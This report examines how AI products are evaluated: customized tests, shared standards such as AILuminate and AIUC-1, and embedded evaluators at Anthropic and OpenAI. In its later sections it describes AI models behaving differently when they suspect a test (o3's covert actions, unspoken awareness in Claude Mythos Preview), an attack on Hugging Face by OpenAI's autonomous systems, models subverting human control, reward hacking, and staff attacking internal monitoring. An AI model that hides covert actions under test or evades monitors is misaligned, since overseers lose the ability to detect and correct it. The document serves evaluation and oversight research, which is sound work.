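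Testers can produce many test cases by varying a small initial set. To test Tookitaki's anti-money laundering assistant, Resaro took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values and numerical and logical errors. Software can also search for failures automatically. *STELLAR* (2026) presents one such tool, which its developers tried on systems including a BMW navigation assistant. The insurer's handlers would still need to check that the generated cases are realistic and that the expected answers are right.

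Whoever marks the answers needs to know the customer's situation. Advice to wait for a plumber may be fine for a dripping tap but dangerous if there is water near the fuse box. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI judge rated answers with and without information about the user's circumstances. The insurer's AI judge should have this information. Even then, it may apply a fixed idea of safety, a problem that *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) attributes to AI judges in general. Handlers should therefore mark a sample of the same answers for comparison.

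The insurer should set severity weights and pass marks before anybody sees the results. It also needs some absolute limits. If the assistant reveals another customer's data even once, the insurer should stop the launch and investigate, however good the total score is.

The tester holds back some of the cases, perhaps a third, from both the developer and the insurer's project team. Otherwise the team may adjust the assistant's instructions until the assistant passes the known cases, without fixing the underlying fault. A secret case needs replacing once the tester has discussed it in detail. The insurer's internal auditors, who have no part in the project, could keep a sealed copy of the cases so that another firm can check the work later.

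Finally, the insurer retests after every change. A new model, a reworded instruction, an updated policy document or a new tool can make the assistant worse without anybody noticing, so the contract should require the developer to announce model changes in advance. The insurer can run a short automated test after each small change, and the full test after larger changes and on regular dates. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) makes a broader legal case for ongoing evaluation, arguing that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about real-world performance. Complaints and corrected answers from real use can supply the next round of test cases.

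### Reading the results

Suppose the assistant fails six of 400 ordinary cases, or 1.5%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. At 50,000 conversations a year, that would mean about 350 to 1,600 failures. This estimate is reliable only if the test cases resemble real conversations, so the insurer should score the hostile cases separately.

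The interval also affects the pass mark. If the insurer allows a failure rate of 2%, the assistant passes with its score of 1.5%, but its true rate could easily be 3%. For serious failures, a cautious insurer would require the top of the interval to be below 2%, which would take a larger test or a better assistant.

A perfect score also leaves doubt. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get another customer's data and fails every time. An assistant that gave the data away in 1% of such attempts would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the result can't rule out a rate near 1%. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. Asking the same 300 questions ten times each would show how consistent the assistant is, but it wouldn't replace 3,000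 different cases, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

Severity weights can matter more than the number of failures. Suppose the insurer compares its assistant, product A, with a competing product B on the same 400 cases:

| Type of failure | Weight | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear answer that the customer can fix by asking again | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong deadline or document list that delays a claim | 10 | 2 | 2 |
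| Customer wrongly told that the policy doesn't cover the damage | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Total failures | | 6 | 14 |
| Weighted score (lower is better) | | 122 | 32 |

Product A has fewer than half as many failures as product B, but product B is much better once the insurer weights failures by severity. The exact weights don't matter much here, because product B comes out ahead as long as one wrongful refusal of cover counts for more than five unclear answers.

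However, the reversal depends on just two serious failures. If both products made such errors equally often, two errors would both fall on product A about one time in four by chance. Weights help the insurer decide what to examine, but they can't make up for a shortage of cases, so it should run several hundred more cases about cover before switching suppliers.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

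AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched a pilot in February 2025 in which organizations carried out customized tests. Every AI application tested had to be live or intended for launch. The 33 participating organizations came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployer's own staff, and the other five served outside users. A human checked or acted on the output in 12 of the 17.

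Accuracy was the most common concern, a priority for at least 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case came next. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for unsafe content in applications that served the public. Most ran a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

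Finding suitable test data was the main difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, had to add new annotations before a computer could mark the answers. Confidentiality restrictions hampered five tests. In three tests, the same input produced different answers at different times, which made the results hard to repeat.

Changi General Hospital's test also shows the value of checking a system's intermediate steps. The hospital's application reads medical reports and recommends follow-up checks under standard guidelines. Softserve, the tester, added two tests to the obvious one of comparing the final recommendation with a doctor's. It compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts, and it ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. These tests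 show whether the application misread the report or applied the guideline wrongly. They used simple scripts rather than a language model to judge the results. They take more effort, so they make most sense where mistakes are dangerous.

Participants also learned to be careful with standard measures. A "faithfulness" score may mean that the source supports everything in an answer, or only that nothing in the answer contradicts the source. If the assistant says an insurance policy covers garden sheds but the policy doesn't mention them, the answer fails under the first meaning and may pass under the second.

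Most testers, including PwC, used language models as judges. PwC warned that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the system it grades, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

The pilot is good evidence that deployers and outside testers can set up a customized test within weeks. It provides little evidence that such tests make applications safer, because IMDA and AI Verify Foundation chose not to see the results. Nobody outside each deployer-tester pair knows how many faults the testers found or whether the deployers fixed them. Companies that join a testing pilot are also probably more willing to be tested than most, and some chose their own partners.

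### Cost and missing skills

Customized tests cost more than reading a developer's report. Many tests in the pilot took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours of work, though a few took hundreds. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, 100 hours would cost $20,000. A large insurer could easily afford that for a service that handles thousands of claims. But the pilot's tests were small, and a test that had to rule out rare failures would cost more. Retests should be cheaper, since the insurer can reuse many of its test cases.

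Some frontier tests are expensive for reasons that don't apply to testing an insurance claims assistant. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testing a claims assistant mostly requires policy documents, past claims and the time of people who understand them.

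Battersby argues that constant testing can even save money by showing that a smaller, cheaper model is just as safe for a particular use. This is plausible, but Battersby was selling the tests, and The Register's report gives no figures. For a small company with a tool that drafts internal notes, spending $20,000 on testing would probably be a waste. The company could try a few dozen of its own cases by hand and spend more only if it began using the tool with customers.

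Many deployers also lack people who know how to test AI. An outside tester can supply much of that skill, but not the knowledge of which answers are correct in the deployer's business. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, the pilot's organizers considered human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Deployers tended to underestimate how much of the experts' time this would take. The insurer would have to release experienced claims handlers from their normal work and should budget for that.

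Governments can supply some of the missing skill. In March 2026, GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, announced a partnership with the federal standards body NIST. NIST's AI center will provide tools and guidance and help test models in agencies' real workflows. Private companies get less help, though they can use the free guidelines in IMDA's starter kit.

A deployer that knows little about testing will struggle to tell a good tester from a bad one. Participants in the Singapore pilot proposed accreditation for testing firms. They also asked for common standards on what to test and how, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result.

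## The case for one shared testing standard

Customized tests do little to help a bank compare two chatbots if different firms designed and graded the tests. Supporters of a shared standard want the same test and grading for every product of the same kind. Most of their proposals concern ordinary products and applications, though the argument for comparable results applies to frontier testing too.

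### What a common test offers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is already a good example of how to compare frontier models. It publishes results from private tests that the company runs on many developers' models. In November 2026, it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each developer had reported results from its own test, nobody could tell whether the gap came from the models or from the questions.

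A common test also stops developers from choosing their own tests. In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues found in *HELM Safety* that developers who reported safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a developer can report only the results that favor its model without saying anything false.

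A shared standard would let small firms split the cost of a larger test. Most testers in the Singapore pilot ran a few hundred cases, while AILuminate, a shared safety test for chatbots, has 12,000 prompts in its official version. Passing all 12,000 would put an upper limit of about 0.025% on a product's failure rate for prompts of that kind, compared with 1% for passing 300. A credit union with one chatbot would not pay for that many cases alone, but several hundred credit unions could pay for them together.

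Regulators and insurers also need results they can compare. MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium that runs AILuminate, makes this argument in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It compares shared AI tests to capital and liquidity ratios, which let a supervisor judge one bank against another. AI providers now cite their own evaluations and banks build their own tests, so examiners have little they can compare. Insurers can learn how test scores relate to claims only if many of their customers take the same test.

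### Management, procedure and behavior

A supplier that says it "meets the standard" could mean several different things. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how a company manages AI. An auditor might check whether someone at the company is responsible for AI risks and whether the company reviews those risks regularly. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the supplier is careful. But as MLCommons (2026) points out, the standard doesn't specify the metrics that would show a model performing within acceptable limits. MLCommons had an interest in pointing this out, because it was launching a program to fill the gap.

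Other standards cover how to run a test. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines one. A "zero draft" is a preliminary text that NIST, the US standards body, writes with public input, then gives to the private committees that develop voluntary standards. NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025. It planned to send the resulting draft to the US committee that contributes to ISO and IEC, where NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor.

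The outline separates verification, validation and testing, which people often mix up. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. For example, a supplier could verify that a bank's chatbot always quotes fees from the table the bank provided, but the bank might still find during validation that customers don't understand the answers. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it follows a strict, repeatable procedure.

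NIST's draft proposes a framework for designing tests and deliberately doesn't prescribe the tests themselves. An organization defines its objectives, turns them into requirements and picks methods that suit its system. Two banks could follow the framework faithfully and get scores that nobody can compare. A prescriptive standard would fix the prompts, the scoring and perhaps the pass mark, so that two competent testers would get roughly the same score. NIST leaves out technical detail because the field is changing too fast, which is a fair reason. But as a result, the draft would do more to improve customized tests than to replace them.

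AILuminate belongs to a third type, standards for measuring what a product does. It comes closest to the single test that supporters of shared testing want.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a test of general-purpose chatbots in 12 hazard categories:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
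- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some applications: sexual content and specialized advice on health, money, law or elections.

MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts. Half are for practice and half form the secret official test, with 1,000 prompts per category in each. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each conversation is one prompt and one answer.

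A group of language models then judges whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. The share of violating answers determines the grade. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold. The rest depend on a reference score, for which MLCommons uses the second-best score among small models with fairly open weights. The table shows what the grades would require if the reference model gave 120 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts, a rate of 1%.

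| Grade | Rule | Violating answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 360 or more |

"Good" is therefore a modest grade, meaning that a product resists harmful requests about as well as a small model that anyone can download. The grades are also imprecise. MLCommons tuned the judging models to avoid passing harmful answers, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. The reference score has the same bias, which cancels out much of the effect, but the margin of error can still span more than one grade.

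The test leaves out much of what a bank needs to know. For specialized advice, the judges check whether an answer includes a disclaimer, not whether it is true, so a chatbot could give bad mortgage advice with a disclaimer and pass. The test also doesn't penalize needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

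AILuminate has grown slowly. An update in February 2025 added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026, MLCommons still called the safety test v1.0. Public results covered English and French, and work on Chinese and Hindi was continuing. A separate test of resistance to jailbreaks was still a v0.5 draft, although MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026. MLCommons had warned that the draft made judging errors too often to be used for high-stakes decisions.

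Even so, the jailbreak results are a warning against relying on the safety grades alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested became less safe under attack. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on its safety rating. A bank whose chatbot is open to the public should expect some attackers, so the safety grade would overstate how safe the chatbot is.

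MLCommons is more neutral than a company that tests its own model, and no single developer controls its test. But developers collectively help to write the test used on their own models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organizations that have taken part in its working group. Companies that sponsored the first version could also choose to have their products included in the initial results.

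### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

AIUC-1 covers AI agents that companies use, so it is an application testing standard. AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, launched it in July 2025. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, AIUC developed it with the research organization MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory for trustworthy AI. The standard has six principles, including privacy, security and safety, and AIUC updates it every quarter.

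To get a certificate, a company must let an accredited auditor examine its agent's production code, settings and logs. The agent must also undergo testing with thousands of hostile prompts, which LRQA, another auditing partner, says is repeated every quarter. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, and Sensiba later gained provisional accreditation. Early adopters include UiPath, Intercom and the voice company ElevenLabs. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable became the first certified coding-agent platform in August 2026, with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market.

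This examines much more of the product than AILuminate does. The link to insurance is also a clever way to keep the tester honest. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, and the claims it receives show where agents actually fail.

But AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which gives it several reasons to want agents to pass. The risk of paying claims counters this only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself, and underwriters at Lloyd's may bear much of them. That risk also doesn't cover harm that leads to no claim. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company. Sensiba, which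 earns money from the audits, calls it the most technically grounded certification for agents.

### A fixed core with optional modules

A shared standard can still be customized if everyone runs the same core tests, adds modules for their sector or use, and follows set rules for changing the pass marks. AILuminate already works partly this way. Its physical and nonphysical hazards are meant as a minimum for every product in every region, but an organization applying the standard can switch off a contextual hazard that doesn't matter for its use. For example, a writing tool for adult novelists might drop the sexual-content tests that a homework helper for children would keep.

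Other projects go further in customizing tests. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page describes a pool of tests from which each use-specific benchmark would draw a subset. Its financial services group, which includes several banks, is working on tests for AI agents. FINOS, an open-source organization for the financial industry, is building its own set of finance-specific tests. A draft standard from the engineering body IEEE, approved by its working group in April 2026, gives a system seven scores for principles such as privacy and fairness. Users select the criteria that fit local law and culture, which makes the scores more relevant locally. But two products with the same privacy score may have met different criteria.

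For a bank's chatbot, the core might be AILuminate's ten physical and nonphysical categories. A finance module could test whether the chatbot confirms a customer's identity, describes fees correctly and recognizes a complaint. The bank would then add a customized test for its own products. Two banks could compare their chatbots on the core and the finance module, but a bank and a hospital could compare theirs only on the core.

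The seller shouldn't decide which modules apply. Suppose a test has twelve categories of equal size, and a product gives violating answers to 10% of prompts in specialized advice and 1% in each of the other categories, for an overall rate of 1.75%. If the reference rate is 1% in every category, the product earns a Fair. Dropping specialized advice from the test would lower the product's rate to 1% and raise its grade to Good, with no change in the product. The standard should therefore specify which modules each use requires, and every published grade should come with a list of what the test left out.

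Pass marks need similar rules. The standard's managers could change them only on announced dates, and never after seeing the results of a product under test. A deployer could set a stricter mark for itself, but a looser one would need a published reason and a different label. A high score on a module shouldn't make up for failing the core.

AILuminate's rules for advertising results are already strict. Companies must state the version of the test and label results from retired versions as obsolete. The product they advertise must have the same system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. A graded model with a new system prompt counts as untested, so a bank can't claim its supplier's grade for a chatbot that uses the bank's own instructions. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, MLCommons proposes adding an expiry date and a definition of what the system may and may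 not do.

A common core doesn't have to be expensive. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models with a method from educational testing that estimates how much each question reveals about the test-taker. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were and how they handled harm that depends on context. On several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score at 97% to 99% lower cost. Ten questions can't rule out rare failures, but a cheap core would leave a small company more money for the modules.

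### What government institutes agreed in 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Singapore and Kenya. In February 2026 it set out eight areas of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they start;
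- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between testing a model at its best and testing it as people will use it;
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

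These are sensible principles, but a tester could follow all eight and still use a different test from everyone else. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed them with its first best-practice document, which is more specific about how to compare models. Evaluators should always grade the answers in the same way, but they may adapt the prompts and settings to each model to find out the best it can do. A shared standard for frontier capabilities may therefore need to fix the grading more firmly than the prompts. For customer applications, the prompts should stay the same for every model, because customers won't rephrase their questions to suit it.

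The July document covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly capability tests. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. A bank would need help with nearly all of these.

In February the network had also listed five open questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured trait could cause harm, what to prioritize on a limited budget, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models. Three members have since published their own answers, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends starting with the decision that the results will inform and running light tests before deep ones. Canada's favors openness except about dangerous material,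 and Singapore's explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems. These are individual members' views, and the network has not yet agreed on how to test whole systems, which are what most enterprises buy. It plans to work on agents next.

### Stale tests, training to the test and local rules

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve, because they can't separate leading models that all get nearly full marks. AILuminate's moving reference helps with this. If the reference in the earlier example improved from 120 violating answers to 60, a product with 100 would drop from Good to Fair without getting any worse. The drawback is that a grade means little without its date, and a buyer can't tell from a change in grade alone whether the product or its competitors changed. A moving pass mark also doesn't add the new questions that new hazards require. AIUC's quarterly updates are better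 suited to that, although frequent changes make old and new certificates harder to compare.

Training to the test is harder to prevent. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and has others in reserve. It also hides its judging models, because a developer could use them as a filter and get a perfect score even if its product wasn't perfectly safe. But the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so a developer who tunes a model on the practice prompts may well do better on the official ones. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, MLCommons has to send the secret prompts to those computers. It can permanently ban developers who cheat, but it relies partly on developers' declarations to catch them.

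The objection about local rules is the strongest of the three. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's first version follows US cultural norms and had no public comment period. Translating the prompts isn't enough to fix this. For a study of Hindi, the Indian group Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 new prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Modules like these can cover a region or an industry, but no shared test will contain one bank's fee table or one insurer's exclusions. Banks that all relied on the same test would also miss the same faults.

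No one yet knows whether shared standards make AI products safer. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. Lane suggests comparing groups that a standard affects with similar groups that it doesn't. Insurers could make a similar comparison by publishing how often certified and uncertified AI agents lead to claims, adjusting for the fact that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

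## The case for placing outside testers inside AI companies

Shared standards and customized tests both examine a finished product. Some people who evaluate frontier models think this is too late and want outsiders to work inside the developer while it trains a model and starts using it internally. These embedded evaluators look for catastrophic risks, such as a model that deceives its developer, rather than testing applications such as a bank's chatbot.

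### Risks that a test before release can miss

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's reasons are good, though it had an interest in the conclusion because it was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

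Developers use new models internally, often long before customers get them. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could do serious damage in that time. It might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor.

Risk also depends on how the company behaves. Software that watches a developer's AI agents for bad behavior is little use if some agents run outside it or nobody responds to its alarms. An outsider who can only use the model can't check for such gaps. Staff from METR found new vulnerabilities in these defenses at two companies that let them in. One spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and another attacked OpenAI's monitoring with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research.

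Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognize Apollo's alignment tests, though this alone doesn't show that recognition changed its behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes an experiment that found such an effect in o3, an older OpenAI model. When researchers removed passages from o3's written reasoning in which it speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only o3's ordinary behavior in the test could have underestimated its rate of covert actions by nearly half.

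Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it knew it was being tested, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to see the model's internal activations, retrain it, and test versions with weaker safeguards. Apollo also thinks outside evaluators should be able to suppress a model's suspicion of tests if its developer can.

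A developer could provide all of that in a secure environment without placing testers inside the company. The case for embedding is stronger for risks from internal use and company practice, because to assess them an evaluator has to watch how people work and ask them questions.

Apollo Research accepts that even an embedded evaluator will know less about a training run than the developer's own staff. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one outside group can use those skills at several developers. This only works if most developers take part, because an evaluator working with a single company would have nothing to compare it with.

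### What the evaluators ask for

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organizations that do this kind of evaluation, so they were partly setting the terms for their own work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

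- Evaluators are independent. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make a payment depend on the findings. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the developer's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
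- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods. This covers lawsuits, and funding has to be secure enough that evaluators don't fear losing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including tools, offices and private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Retaliation is probably the hardest of these to prevent, because a developer can punish an evaluator without suing, by not inviting it back.

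The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, as one way to put such terms in writing. METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) were early adopters. Transluce also plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which would let readers see where those conditions fell short. The signatories say the field still needs to do far more to codify and enforce such terms. They also see embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement.

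*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a broader system in January. Its dozens of authors include staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not all of them endorse every claim. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an evaluation of one component can look reassuring while the danger comes from a poorly secured computer or a bad management decision.

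Several of the paper's safeguards would make auditors more independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would face a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

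Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can have in the result:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at company-wide risks | The near-term goal for leading developers |
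| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels are useful because "independent audit" could otherwise mean almost anything. They also help set expectations for embedded evaluators. If nobody can yet reach AAL-4, even an embedded evaluator with good access can't rule out that the company is hiding something important.

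### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised much the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement announced that month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This pledge is much weaker, because a company could keep it while giving outsiders far less access than an employee has.

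Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give METR this access. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The open letter would also rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, which is worth checking for any large consulting firm.

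OpenAI's program came a month later. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Apollo's task, set out in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

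| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records; free conversation only with pre-approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
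| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose this and its effect on the findings | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo may explain their effect | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information; Transluce may disclose whether they affected its conclusions |

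Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. This screening is a reasonable precaution, but it would also let OpenAI keep out a harsh critic.

METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of role supplementation. The four assessors will mostly study different questions, so for now they do little to check one another's work.

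Transluce's terms with OpenAI are better than the ones OpenAI had published a year earlier, which required OpenAI's approval for publication and kept the agreement confidential. Transluce has editorial control of its report and has published the conditions in detail. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

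The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because danger during internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that such a model deceives OpenAI's staff, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Anthropic's terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto under the new arrangement.

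Yet the report based on deeper access was the most heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, includes METR's main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only a company risk report, which probably contained fewer secrets. Evaluators with more access see more secrets, so their reports may become harder for others to check.

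### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

The sharpest criticism of embedded evaluation appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not.

METR has close ties to the people whose work it evaluates. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR also accepts free tokens from AI companies, but not cash. Gyges traces further links through the funder Coefficient Giving. Its main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient funded the organization from which METR grew, and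 Gyges believes that some of Coefficient's money still reaches METR through another grant-maker. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended this.

Another concern is that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is the weakest of the objections, because a small team can investigate a few important questions without watching everything. But METR is too small to supervise Anthropic as a whole, and since November it has also had to staff its work with OpenAI.

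The objection to METR's lack of authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. Under the terms announced in October, METR can now publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it or continue the arrangement.

METR's best defense is openness. It disclosed the social ties itself, and its agreement lets it state when redactions affect a finding. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the fullest argument for this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would have to trust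 that METR wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. If publishing the evidence became normal, companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

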